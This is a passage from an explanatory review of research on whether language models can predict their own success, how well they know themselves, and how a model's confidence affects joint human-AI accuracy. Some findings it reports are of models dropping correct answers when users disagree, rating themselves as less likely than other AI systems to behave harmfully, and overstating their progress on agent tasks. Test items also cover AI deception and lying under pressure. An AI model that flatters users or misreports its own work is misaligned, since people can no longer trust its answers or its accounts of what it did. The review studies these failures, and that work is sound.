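Gemini's 77% was an improvement on its advance estimates, which averaged 99%. All three models separated successes from failures slightly better before the work than after it, even though they had less information. With 100 problems, none of these differences is statistically significant, but Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible solution may distract the reviewer from the difficulty of the problem. In one case, a model initially gave the agent a 45% chance of adding a dark-mode setting to a web browser, because it doubted that the agent would know the exact name of an internal option. It raised its estimate to 82% after seeing a tidy solution, but that solution failed.

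Agents' confidence usually fell as they worked, but about as much for solutions that would succeed as for those that would fail. Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate of its chance of success was 58% a quarter of the way through, 37% at the halfway point and 17% at three quarters. The halfway estimate was much closer to the true success rate of 27% than the first, so calibration improved. Over the same period, its AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.52, making its estimates almost useless for deciding which tasks to stop.

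Telling the reviewer to look for bugs also reduced overconfidence. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the instruction lowered estimates for good and bad solutions by about the same amount, and a simple numerical correction would have worked better. For the other two models, it lowered estimates more for bad solutions than for good ones, but this difference could be due to chance.

Final estimates are more useful on some kinds of task. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave five open-weight models research questions that required long web searches. After the agents finished, their stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an average AUROC of 0.85. At the halfway point, neither stated confidence nor any measure based on token probabilities exceeded 0.60.

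Li and colleagues attribute the late improvement to agents changing direction. In one example, an agent looking for a headmaster who later became an ambassador was only 55% confident after four searches. It then tried a new combination of clues and found the right man. Its earlier confidence was a poor guide to the final result because it reflected searches the agent later abandoned. On the main set of web questions, agents changed direction in at least 87% of runs.

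The contrast with software may come from the evidence available at the end of a task. A researcher who has found a person matching every clue has good reason to be confident, while faulty code can look correct until someone runs the right test.

An estimate made before an attempt also can't account for everything that happens during it. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a small model to predict its own results. It learned to recognise from its first step which tasks it would fail, but was worse at telling successful attempts from failed ones at the same task. An agent that completes a task half the time can't do much better than report 50% before it starts.

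### Tasks that combine several skills

A model can be well calibrated about each step of a long task and still be badly overconfident about completing it, because it has to get many steps right. If failures are independent, a model that succeeds 80% of the time at each of two skills will complete only 64% of tasks that need both. A model with a 98% chance of success at each of 20 steps will complete about 67% of tasks.

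*MIRROR* (Wang, 2026) compared 16 models' confidence with their accuracy on 112 tasks, which covered every pairing of eight subject areas. Every model's average confidence that it would get these tasks right was above 73%, but every model's accuracy was below 54%. Some of this overconfidence may not come from combining subjects, since the models were also overconfident about single subjects. Wang tried to allow for this by subtracting the error on one of the two subjects alone, and a large error remained for every model. Only one of the 16, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was a leading commercial model, and it is now old.

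A further experiment tested whether models would use information about their weaknesses. Wang recorded how often the models went ahead on their own in a weak subject and got the answer wrong.

| What the model received | Rate of such failures |
|---|---|
| No information about its abilities | 60.0% |
| Its own scores by subject | 60.5% |
| Its scores and an instruction to act on them | 51.4% |
| An outside program that decided for it | 14.3% |

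The last figure makes the outside program look better than it was, because tasks the program handed to someone else no longer counted as the model's failures. The model would have got about 39% of those tasks right. When the tasks went to a helper who was right only half the time, the overall success rate rose from 37% to 48%, a useful but much smaller gain.

Wang concludes that models know their limits but don't act on them. The experiment shows that giving a model its scores isn't enough to change its behaviour. It is weaker evidence that the models already knew their limits, since Wang's main measure of self-knowledge compares accuracy under two question formats and doesn't include confidence. In the contract game, decisions followed estimates closely, which also seems to conflict with Wang's conclusion. But models in that game had to state their chances of success just before each decision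 and were told the exact penalty for failure. A model may act on its own estimate when it has to produce one, even if it doesn't act on a table of past scores.

### Better calibration without better discrimination

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, ending with GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. One set of tasks, GAIA, has 165 questions that require web searches, calculations and work with files. The other, τ-bench, simulates customer service, and the researchers used 26 airline tasks, such as changing a booking. Each model attempted every task five times. The models stated their confidence after finishing, so the results measure how well agents judge completed work rather than how well they choose tasks in advance.

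Calibration improved clearly in newer models, especially Claude models. On GAIA, Opus 4.7 was slightly underconfident. On τ-bench, all models remained overconfident, and only the newer Claude models improved, though modestly.

Discrimination followed a different pattern. On GAIA, most models' confidence helped somewhat to pick out right answers, but newer models were generally no better at this than older ones, and some were worse. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench, but from a very low level. For most models, keeping only the answers with the highest confidence gave no better results than keeping answers at random. Only Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.7 did better, by a modest amount.

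Newer models are better at estimating how often they succeed overall, but not much better at predicting which tasks they will fail. This helps a company forecast the overall error rate, but it helps much less with choosing which refunds a person should check.

Rabanser and colleagues suggest that τ-bench may give agents more clues about whether they are succeeding, because its simulated customers react to what the agent does. Faulty grading can also distort the results. The team left out 24 of the original 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in them, such as wrong answer keys. Calibration looked considerably better without those tasks.

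They also address the objection that a sufficiently capable model would be reliable anyway. They accept this for a model that never fails, but reply that current agents are far from that point. The GAIA results support this reply, since accuracy rose steadily over the two years while discrimination stayed much the same.

### Small models and a frontier model

*Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, October 2026) compared two small models with nine billion parameters each and GLM-5.2, a leading open-weight model with 744 billion. Each task required typing commands in a terminal to configure systems, repair code or process data. Before starting a task, each model saw only a description of it and estimated its chance of completing it. The researchers then measured the true chance by having each model attempt every task up to 32 times.

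All three models were overconfident, the largest model the least. On TBLite, a set of 100 tasks, the gaps between estimated and actual success rates were 13, 22 and 38 percentage points. On a harder set, they were 15, 24 and 41.

These gaps depend heavily on how often each model succeeds. The last two columns of the table show what would have happened on TBLite if every model had reported 80% for every task. Those columns and the average estimates are calculated from the published figures.

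| Model | Actual success | Average estimate | Gap in points | Brier score | Gap at a constant 80% | Brier score at a constant 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 73% | 86% | 13 | 0.21 | 7 | 0.20 |
| Tmax-9B | 55% | 77% | 22 | 0.30 | 25 | 0.31 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42% | 80% | 38 | 0.40 | 38 | 0.39 |

GLM-5.2's estimates were closer to the truth mainly because it completed more tasks. The three models would have ranked in the same order, with almost the same Brier scores, even if they couldn't tell one task from another. On one task involving a server that checks users' identities, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both predicted an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of its 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

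The estimates varied between tasks, but Suvarna and colleagues don't report an AUROC, so their results don't show which model best predicted its own failures. A user can still trust GLM-5.2's average estimate more than the small models', whatever the reason.

Their study contains better evidence for a link with capability. They gave each model the records of 32 attempts by Qwen3.5-9B at the same task and asked it to pick the one most likely to have succeeded. On TBLite, a random choice would have been right 42% of the time and a perfect judge 85%. Qwen3.5-9B reached 54%, Tmax-9B 55% and GLM-5.2 65%. Recognising hard tasks couldn't help, because all the attempts were at the same task. GLM-5.2 was also the best judge of its own attempts. These results fit the argument that judging work draws on the same knowledge as doing it, although the comparison includes only one large model and covers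 only finished work.

### Results from models of late 2026

Newer agents still overestimate themselves. *ArchEval v0.5* (July 2026) had agents design computer chips and predict each design's performance before a simulator measured it. The typical prediction was off by 81% to 99%, depending on the agent, and agents overestimated their designs in 65% of runs. Agents could also give a range, but the measured result fell within it at most 22% of the time.

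In *EmbodiedMonitor*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested eight newer models in November, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Each model controlled a simulated figure in furnished rooms and attempted 100 tasks, which ranged from waving a hand to finding bread, eating it and then lying down. In about half of the runs, the simulator interfered at least once, for example by making the figure drop something.

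Before starting, the models predicted which parts of the task they would complete and gave their confidence that this prediction was exactly right. The AUROC of these estimates ranged from 0.72 for Gemini 3.8 Flash to 0.87 for GPT-6 Luna, well above the 0.53 to 0.64 that Kaddour and colleagues found on software problems. The difference doesn't show that newer models are better at predicting their own success, because the tasks here included both waving and much harder tasks with several stages, and mixing easy and hard tasks raises AUROC.

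Yang and colleagues found that models completing more tasks also tended to judge their progress and predict the outcome more accurately. Part of this link is automatic. If a model always forecasts complete success, its forecasts will be right exactly as often as it succeeds, so completing more tasks will make it look like a better forecaster.

Discrimination shows no such clear link to capability. GPT-6.1 Terra completed more tasks than GPT-6.1 Sol, but Sol's advance estimates had a higher AUROC (0.77 against 0.74). Claude Haiku 5.5 also completed more tasks than Claude Sonnet 5.5, but Sonnet's estimates had the higher AUROC (0.80 against 0.76). With only 100 tasks per model, differences this small could easily be due to chance.

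All eight models also overestimated how much they had done, by 11 to 22 percentage points late in a task. In one run, the simulator made the figure drop its bread, which landed in plain view on the floor. The figure was as hungry as before, but the model saw its empty hand and reported, with 88% confidence, that it had made progress because the bread had apparently been eaten.

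## Whether models know themselves or only what is difficult

A good AUROC may mean that a model's confidence reflects its own abilities, or only that it reflects which questions are hard for any model, as in the earlier example of simple sums and obscure birthdays.

Researchers separate the two explanations by having an outsider make the same forecast. The outsider can be another model, or the same model asked about AI systems in general. If a model predicts its own results better than the outsider, it probably has access to information that the outsider lacks, which researchers call privileged access. If the outsider does equally well, the forecast didn't require self-knowledge.

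Suppose models A and B each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. They get the same 50 right and the same 30 wrong, and each gets 10 right that the other gets wrong. Someone who predicted A's results by copying B's would be correct on 80 questions. Only the other 20 can show whether A's predictions about its own results reflect anything specific to A. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues found only a small difference on questions of this kind.

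### Predicting which answers are right

In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao and colleagues trained two large open models, Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, to predict which exam questions each of them would answer correctly. When the predictor could see the answers, Qwen was better than Llama at judging both models' answers, probably because it had more knowledge of the material. When the predictor saw only the questions, neither model had an advantage in predicting its own results. Llama predicted its own results correctly 77.6% of the time, and Qwen predicted Llama's results correctly 78.2% of the time. But Llama gets about 78% of such questions right, so predicting success every time would have worked as well, and the comparison had little chance of revealing self-knowledge.

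Xiao and colleagues also trained a smaller model on the past results of eight models. It predicted each model's correctness better than predictors trained on that model's results alone, with an AUROC 0.041 higher on average. Other models' results helped because models tend to fail on the same questions.

In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting (2026) asked 20 models to predict, yes or no, whether they could answer each of several thousand questions before they tried. The models broadly agreed about which factual questions were hard. They differed mainly in how hard a question had to be before they said no.

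Moran and Whiting then compared a model's own judgement, averaged over 20 attempts, with the average judgement of the whole group. For Claude 3 Haiku on general knowledge, its own judgement had an AUROC of 0.62 and the group's had 0.75. For GPT-4o the figures were 0.73 and 0.75. The group did better in six of seven such comparisons and nearly tied in the seventh. Averaging across models weakens this evidence against self-knowledge, because it cancels out individual models' errors. The group could do better even if each model had a little self-knowledge.

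Their comparison of pairs of models avoids this problem. When one model predicts that it can answer a question and another predicts that it can't, the first should do better if both can judge their own abilities. On general knowledge, the correlation between differences in confidence and differences in results was only 0.037, and it disappeared among models with similar accuracy. However, a yes-or-no answer is a coarse measure of confidence.

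The correlation was higher on one set of mathematics problems, at 0.072, because models trained to reason often solved the problem when asked only whether they could. Moran and Whiting don't count this as self-knowledge. A user who gets a correct warning may not mind how the model arrived at it, but a model that solves the problem first has already done much of the work that an advance estimate is meant to avoid.

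#### Questions on which models differ

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence that models contain some information specific to themselves, in *Masked by Consensus*. They trained probes on the activations of three small open models as each model read a question. Some probes predicted whether that model would answer correctly, and others predicted whether a different model would. Across all questions, a model's own activations gave no consistent advantage. But pairs of models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics problems, which left little room for an advantage to appear.

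Ashuach and colleagues therefore looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On factual questions, a model's own activations now predicted its results better than another model's did. The advantage was small, at about 0.015 to 0.034 in AUROC when the other models included a larger one, and there was no advantage on mathematics. One plausible reason is that the facts a model knows depend on what it happened to learn in training, while models mostly find the same calculations difficult.

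This way of choosing questions exaggerates the advantage somewhat. If a probe on Gemma's activations detects that Gemma knows the answer, it will tend to predict that Llama knows it too, and on these questions that prediction is always wrong. But the probe can make this mistake only if Gemma's activations contain information specific to Gemma, so the result is still evidence that such information exists, although a probe can't show whether the model uses it.

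### Predicting other kinds of behaviour

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, applied the same test to behaviour more broadly. They studied nine models, three of them both with and without reasoning, on nine evaluations covering topics such as bias, lying under pressure and breaking rules. In one evaluation, they measured how often a model gave up a correct answer in each exam subject when a user disagreed, then asked the model to predict these rates. The table shows how strongly various predictions correlated with what the models did, averaged over models and evaluations.

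| Source of the prediction | Correlation with behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, shown its own record in other situations | 0.19 |
| A separate model, shown the same record | 0.28 |
| The model, shown the exact test items | 0.24 |
| The model, shown the items but asked about capable AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| Other models' predictions about themselves from the items, averaged | 0.35 |
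| Other models' measured behaviour, averaged | 0.53 |

Predictions improved when models saw the test items, but not when they were asked about themselves. The difference between 0.24 and 0.28 could easily be chance. Models' predictions from the items correlated almost as well with other models' behaviour (0.25) as with their own (0.27). Blandfort and Pawar conclude that models have learned how AI assistants behave in general, probably from text about them. Larger and newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, showed no detectable improvement, although the results can't rule out a small one.

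Models gave more flattering answers when asked about themselves. Given only a description, they predicted rates of harmful behaviour about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general.

Most of these evaluations don't measure whether answers are right. One measured accuracy in different exam subjects, but only about 4% of the reliable variation between subjects was specific to a particular model. If every model is worse at law than at biology, a model that predicts this about itself shows almost no knowledge of how it differs from the others. There is more for a model to know about itself at the level of individual facts, as the disagreements in Ashuach and colleagues' study show.

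#### Evidence for privileged access

Other studies of behaviour have found that models have an advantage in predicting themselves. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Binder and colleagues, who trained one model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations and trained a second model on the same records. The first model predicted its own behaviour more accurately than the second model did. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises the objection that models predict each other better the more alike they are, and that a model is most like itself. On this view, a close copy with no access to the model's activations might do nearly as well.

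Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, found that models without any special training generally predicted themselves better than other models predicted them. The tasks included predicting a particular word of their own reply, such as the fifth, and their eventual choice in an ethical dilemma. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that models' explanations of their own behaviour helped observers predict it more than explanations by other models did, even when those other models were stronger.

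Two studies from August 2026, however, found no consistent advantage for models predicting their own behaviour. In *Would this change your answer?*, researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict how changes to a prompt would affect a model's behaviour. Each model learned to predict the other as well as the other learned to predict itself. In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, success seemed to depend at least as much on the predicting model's general capability as on whether it was predicting itself.

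*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) used much simpler outsiders, small classifiers that saw only a basic representation of the input. Earlier researchers had shown that models could learn to predict labels derived from their own activations. The classifiers predicted these labels about as well, so the task hadn't required access to the activations. Singh and colleagues also argue that privileged access isn't enough for introspection, because a model uses its activations in everything it does, including judging whether a review is positive. This further requirement doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know which answers to trust.

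*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 review, concludes that privileged access is possible for some tasks but neither universal nor reliable. This fits the evidence, though most of the positive results concern words and choices, and a model that can predict its own answer may still not know whether the answer is right.

### Delegating questions and avoiding an earlier answer

*Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) used two games based on animal experiments to test whether models act on information about themselves.

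In the Delegate Game, a model first answers a set of questions so that the researcher knows which ones it gets wrong. Later, it sees each question again and chooses whether to answer it or hand it to a teammate whose past results it has seen. The team tries to get as many right as possible, so a model that knows itself should hand over the questions it would get wrong.

A model could also do well by handing over questions that look hard. Ackerman therefore controlled for visible clues, such as the subject, the length of the question and, for scientific questions, human ratings of difficulty. For some models, Ackerman also controlled for the model's own guess at how many college-educated people would know the answer. The remaining correlation between answering a question and having got it right earlier was statistically significant for many of the 17 model versions, but never exceeded 0.3.

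For models with available token probabilities, Ackerman also measured how widely each model spread its probability over the answer options. Decisions to delegate correlated more closely with this uncertainty, at nearly 0.5 for the best model. Some models therefore acted on an internal signal that only imperfectly predicted which answers were right.

The models often relied on visible clues as much as on this signal, and sometimes misread them. Several were more likely to delegate questions with numerical answers, although they were better than average at those. Nearly 30% of the clues that predicted delegation did so in the wrong direction.

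Newer models generally did better, which is some evidence that self-knowledge grows with capability, since newer models also tend to be more capable. The trend was statistically significant on three of the four sets of questions. But GPT-5 did poorly, possibly because it was too reluctant to delegate. Only Claude Sonnet 3.5 ever raised the team's score above what the better partner would have achieved alone. The newest models in the study date from August 2025.

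Ackerman didn't compare each model's choices with another model's, so the game is not a full test of self-knowledge. Some questions are hard for language models but not for people, and a model that recognised these would pass the controls without knowing anything specific to itself.

In the Second Chance Game, a model sees a question it has answered before, is told that its answer was wrong, and has to give a different one. It can't see the earlier answer, so it has to work out what it would have said. Ackerman compared the results with those from a version in which the model was told only that its response had been lost, because a change of wording alone can alter an answer.

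Many models changed their answers more often when told they had been wrong, and newer models tended to do so more. Even the best changed their answers only about half as often as they should have. Ackerman considered whether the models were guessing, picking implausible options or answering more randomly. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini gave results on both sets of questions that none of these strategies could explain. Recognising hard questions wouldn't help in this game, but recognising a tempting answer might. Different models are often drawn to the same answers.

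### Why models miss errors they make consistently

In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) investigated what signal a model learns to use when trained to predict its own accuracy. They trained ten small open models on multiple-choice questions about science, medicine or arithmetic. Before answering, each model had to estimate the probability it would give to the correct option.

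They compared this estimate with the model's actual accuracy and with its consistency, which measures how far the model concentrates its probability on one option:

consistency = 1 − (entropy of the model's probabilities ÷ log of the number of options)

Consistency is 0 if the model spreads its probability evenly across the options and 1 if it puts it all on one option. Suppose a model gives 94% to one of four options and 2% to each of the others. Its consistency is about 0.79 whether or not the favoured option is right, but its accuracy on the question is 94% if that option is right and 2% if it is wrong.

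The models' confidence followed accuracy on questions close to the training data and consistency on more distant ones. After Qwen3.5-9B was trained on arithmetic, its confidence on new arithmetic questions correlated at 0.99 with its accuracy and 0.84 with its consistency. When Yax and colleagues trained the same model on medicine and tested it on medical topics outside the training set, the correlations were 0.81 with accuracy and 0.94 with consistency. The confidence of models trained on arithmetic also followed consistency when the questions were about science or medicine.

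Confidence that follows consistency has the same weakness as confidence based on repeated answers. It can reveal that a model is guessing, but not that it makes the same mistake every time. In the medical test, Qwen3.5-9B's confidence never fell below 25%, the success rate of random guessing, even on the many questions where its chance of choosing the right option was close to zero.

Yax and colleagues say that tracking consistency is like first-person knowledge because it draws on the model's own state. They compare tracking accuracy near the training data to third-person knowledge because the model has learned from its record how well it does on certain topics, as an outside observer could. That record can reveal a consistent error, but only on familiar topics. All ten models were small and answered without reasoning, so larger models that reason first might do better.

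These results make it harder to say whether models know themselves or only what is difficult. Consistency is a property of the model itself, though not the one a user needs to know about. It may also overlap with difficulty, since models are probably least consistent on questions that other models also find hard. Yax and colleagues didn't test whether one model could predict another's consistency.

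### When a signal of difficulty is enough

A signal of difficulty can help a person who uses only one model decide which answers to check. In the example at the start of the section, models A and B each get 40 of 100 questions wrong, and 30 of those questions are the same. A person who checked A's answers to the 40 questions that B fails would find 30 of A's 40 errors, compared with about 16 by checking 40 chosen at random.

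The same signal does not help someone choose between the two models. A person who knew which model could answer each question would get 70 right answers, but a person with only a warning that is identical for both models would get 60, the same as from using either model alone. In practice, the warnings may differ because one model has a lower threshold for answering yes. Moran and Whiting's results suggest that sending each question to the more confident model would then often mean choosing that model.

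A signal of difficulty also fails when a model has unusual gaps. Suppose a hospital uses a model trained mainly on adult medicine. The model might usually get routine questions about infants wrong, even if most models could answer them easily. A signal based on what is difficult for most models would then give no warning. The hospital would need either a model that could detect its own gap or a record of the model's past mistakes.

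On unfamiliar tasks, a model's sense of difficulty may be wrong. Pareto AI's *LLM Metacognition*, an account of an early stage of Moran and Whiting's work, warns that such a signal could do well in testing but fail in unusual, high-stakes cases. That is plausible, but the experiment it describes didn't test the claim, because it used general-knowledge questions that were almost certainly in the models' training data.

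*Wrong and More Confident* (2026) gives more direct evidence from a graduate economics exam. Models rated how hard each problem was without solving it. They answered 38% of problems correctly in the quarter they rated hardest, and about 67% in both the easiest quarter and the next easiest. The ratings therefore identified the hardest problems but did not separate the two easiest groups. Adding a misleading detail hurt performance most on problems the models had rated easy. A person who checked only the problems the models rated hard would have missed many of these errors.

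## When a less accurate model makes the better partner

A model's confidence helps only if it changes how its answers are used. A person might keep their own answer when the model is unsure, check the doubtful answers, or pass them to someone else. Li and Steyvers worked out how accurate a person and an AI can be together if the person keeps their own answer whenever the AI's confidence is too low. They found that the less accurate of two AIs can give the better joint result, which they call an inversion.

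### The switch point

Suppose a person and an AI answer the same multiple-choice question, and the person then decides which answer to use. The person should use the AI's answer whenever it is more likely to be right than their own. Since the AI's chance of being right rises with its confidence, the person should follow the AI only when its confidence is above a certain level, called the switch point.

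If a person is right 70% of the time and the AI is well calibrated, the person should switch to the AI's answer when its confidence exceeds 70%. If the AI is overconfident, the switch point might be a stated confidence of 95%. The joint result is the same in both cases, provided the person knows how the AI's confidence relates to its success. The result therefore doesn't depend on the AI's calibration, but it does depend on its discrimination, which is how well its confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones.

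Let h be the person's accuracy and a the AI's. Li and Steyvers assume that the AI's confidence, measured on a log-odds scale, follows a normal curve for right answers and another of the same width for wrong answers. The distance between the averages of the two curves, in standard deviations, is d. It determines the AUROC:

AUROC = Φ(d/√2)

The function Φ converts standard deviations into a proportion, so it reverses the function z used earlier. If x is the AI's confidence in standard deviations above its average for wrong answers, then by Bayes' rule

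odds that the AI is right = a/(1 − a) × e^(dx − d²/2)

At the switch point, these odds equal the person's own odds of being right, h/(1 − h). Solving for x gives

switch point x* = [ln(h/(1 − h)) − ln(a/(1 − a))]/d + d/2

The share of the AI's wrong answers that fall below the switch point is W = Φ(x*), and the share of its right answers that do so is R = Φ(x* − d). Then

joint accuracy = a(1 − R) + h[aR + (1 − a)W]

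The first term covers tasks where the person follows the AI's answer and it is right, and the second covers tasks where the person keeps their own answer and it is right.

### A worked example

Suppose a person who is right 70% of the time can work with either of two models. One is right 70% of the time with an AUROC of 0.85, and the other is right 75% of the time but with an AUROC of 0.65. The table shows what the formula predicts for 100 tasks.

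| | 70% model | 75% model |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| Person follows the AI, which is right | 53.8 | 57.6 |
| Person follows the AI, which is wrong | 7.0 | 14.4 |
| Person keeps their own answer | 39.3 | 28.0 |
| Own answers that are right | 27.5 | 19.6 |
| Total right | 81.3 | 77.2 |

The 75% model makes fewer mistakes, but it is highly confident in more of them, so the person accepts twice as many wrong answers from it. To match the 70% model, it would have to be right just over 80% of the time. In this example, the difference in AUROC makes up for about ten percentage points of accuracy.

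The result depends on how good the person is.

| Person's accuracy alone | With the 70% model | With the 75% model |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 72% | 75% |
| 50% | 75% | 75% |
| 70% | 81% | 77% |
| 90% | 92% | 90% |

A person who is right 30% of the time should overrule the AI only when the AI's answer has less than a 30% chance of being right. With the 75% model, that almost never happens, so the joint accuracy is the model's own. With the 70% model, it happens on about 12 tasks in 100, and the person gets fewer than four of those right. Good discrimination helps little when the person rarely has a better answer to replace a doubtful one. The two models give the same joint accuracy when the person is right about half the time.

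A real person is surer of some answers than others. Li and Steyvers also give a version of the formula that averages over this variation, and it produces inversions too.

In a separate paper, *The Importance of Metacognitive Sensitivity in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Li and Steyvers compared that version of the formula with data from 4,000 pairings of a person and an image classifier, using deliberately distorted photographs. For each photograph, a statistical rule picked whichever answer was more likely to be right, given how accurate the person and the classifier had been in the past at that level of confidence. The formula's predictions correlated at 0.92 with the accuracy of the rule's choices. But better discrimination in the classifier raised joint accuracy only about half as much as the formula predicted (a regression coefficient of 0.07 rather than 0.15). One possible reason is that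 the same photographs were hard for both partners. Because a rule made every choice, the comparison doesn't show whether people would choose as well.

### The experiment with people

Li and Steyvers tested that with 110 people. Each person watched coloured dots scroll down a screen for three seconds and judged which of four colours was the most common. There were 150 dots of one colour and 100 of each of the others. Participants gave an answer and a confidence rating, saw the AI's answer and confidence, and could then change their minds. They were shown the right answer after each of the 100 trials, so they could learn how far to trust the AI.

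Each person worked with one of five AI assistants. The table's last column applies the simpler formula to each group's accuracy before advice.

| AI accuracy | AI AUROC | People before advice | People after advice | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% | 66% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% | 71% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% | 75% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% | 82% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% | 78% |

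Among the four assistants with 66% accuracy, people did better with those that had a higher AUROC. People were right 78% of the time with the assistant that had 55% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.99, compared with at most 57% on their own. They did better with it than with three of the four more accurate assistants.

The less accurate assistant's advantage is clearest against the assistants with AUROCs of 0.50 and 0.76. Against the one with 0.89, the people it helped reached 78% accuracy, compared with 73%, but they had also started four points higher. If both groups had started at 55%, the formula would predict 77% and 76%. Li and Steyvers allowed for whether each person's first answer was right and still found a statistically significant difference, so some advantage probably remains, though it may be smaller than five points.

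People in every group came within four points of the formula, which is impressive because the formula assumes an ideally rational person. But they had the help of a number on a scale, immediate feedback and 100 similar trials, and few chatbot users have any of these.

### How realistic are these AUROCs?

An AUROC of 0.99 is far above what researchers usually measure in real models. *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (2026) reports AUROCs for the stated confidence of 33 models on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 0.77 and GPT-5.4 only 0.65.

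Some results on medical questions are better. In *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026), GPT-5 reached an AUROC of 0.92, though on only 135 trials. *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026) reports AUROCs between 0.78 and 0.90 on about 1,270 questions for six newer models that assign a probability to the option they choose. Even at 0.90, a wrong answer gets a higher confidence score than a right one about ten times as often as at 0.99.

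The worked example, with AUROCs of 0.85 and 0.65, is closer to real models than the experiment is. But for the less accurate model to be the better partner, a large gap in AUROC has to coincide with a small gap in accuracy in the opposite direction, which is less common. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026) gives figures for three small models that scored educational assessments.

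| Model | Accuracy | AUROC | Joint accuracy with a marker who is right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku | 91.7% | 0.86 | 95.5% |
| Gemini Lite | 89.5% | 0.68 | 92.1% |
| GPT Nano | 88.2% | 0.76 | 92.8% |

The last column again comes from Li and Steyvers's formula. GPT Nano overtakes the more accurate Gemini Lite, but by less than one percentage point. Claude Haiku beats both because it has the highest accuracy and AUROC. These predictions are rough, particularly for Gemini Lite, which used only three confidence values and so doesn't fit the formula's smooth curves.

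### When people and models fail on the same tasks

The formula uses the same figure, h, for the person's accuracy whether or not the AI is right, so it assumes that the person does as well on the tasks the AI gets wrong as on the rest. This is plausible for the dots, where every display had the same numbers of each colour, but much less plausible for exam questions.

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on questions about science, long texts, facts that required a search, and conversations in which an AI might be deceiving someone. GPT-5-mini got 68.9% right, compared with 49.9% for a majority vote among several people. The researchers then used confidence to decide whose answer to accept on each question, with cut-offs tuned on separate questions. The best method reached 69.3%, only 0.4 points above the model alone.

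On a subset of the questions, GPT-5-mini's confidence had an AUROC of about 0.81. If the AUROC were the same on the whole set, Li and Steyvers's formula would predict a joint accuracy of about 73%. Most of the predicted gain did not appear, because people also did worse on the questions the model more often got wrong. On the questions where the model's confidence was lowest, the people's vote was right 35.2% of the time, compared with 37.7% for the model's own answers.

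People often missed the same questions as GPT-5-mini, which was wrong on 31.1% of them. If people had been right on half of those, as they were overall, they could have corrected the model on about 15.5% of all questions, but they could do so on only 8.9%. Even with perfect knowledge of when to switch, the joint accuracy would have been about 78%.

Confidence was also no better than chance on the deception questions, with an AUROC of about 0.50. This was unfortunate because people's errors and the model's overlapped less on two of the three sets of deception questions than elsewhere. In one set, people tended to notice when an AI was trying to get an email address, while the model tended to notice suspicious links. The people were crowd workers, so experts might have corrected more of the model's errors, especially on the science questions.

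Shared failures can make a pair less accurate than either member alone. Imagine a person who always reports 70% confidence and an AI that reports 60% on half the tasks and 80% on the other half. Both are perfectly calibrated, so both are right 70% of the time overall. Suppose the person is right on only 40% of the tasks where the AI reports 60%, and on all of the others. The switch rule keeps the person's answers on the first half, where the person is weak, and uses the AI's on the second half, where the person is always right. Joint accuracy is then 60%. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026) cites a general result of this kind. Given only calibrated confidence from two or more predictors, no nontrivial fixed rule for combining them can guarantee doing at least as well as the worse predictor.

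*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) presents a model in which a more accurate AI can make a doctor slightly less accurate. If the doctor and the AI both rely on the same shadow on an X-ray, their agreement adds little, and a doctor who treats the AI's opinion as independent counts the shadow twice. For example, when a doctor is right 76% of the time and the AI shares 90% of its evidence with the doctor, raising the AI's accuracy from 56% to 65% lowers the doctor's accuracy with its help from 75.7% to 75.1%.

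The overlap between a person's evidence and an AI's varies by subject. Using data from people who answered exam questions with AI help, Kong and colleagues estimated that people already had about 20% of the AI's evidence in mathematics, 4% in physics and almost none in moral reasoning. A less accurate model is therefore more likely to be the better partner where the person knows things that the model doesn't, such as a patient's history or a company's unwritten rules.

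### Declining the doubtful half

A system can also use a model's confidence to decide which answers to withhold, without a person answering first. When Cacioli kept only the more confident half of each small model's trivia answers, as described earlier, two of the models swapped places in the accuracy ranking.

| Model | AUROC | All answers | More confident half | Other half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
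| Llama 3 base | 0.85 | 47.8% | 74.0% | 22% |
| Llama 3 instruct | 0.83 | 58.4% | 82.8% | 34% |
| Gemma-2 | 0.76 | 62.7% | 80.1% | 45% |

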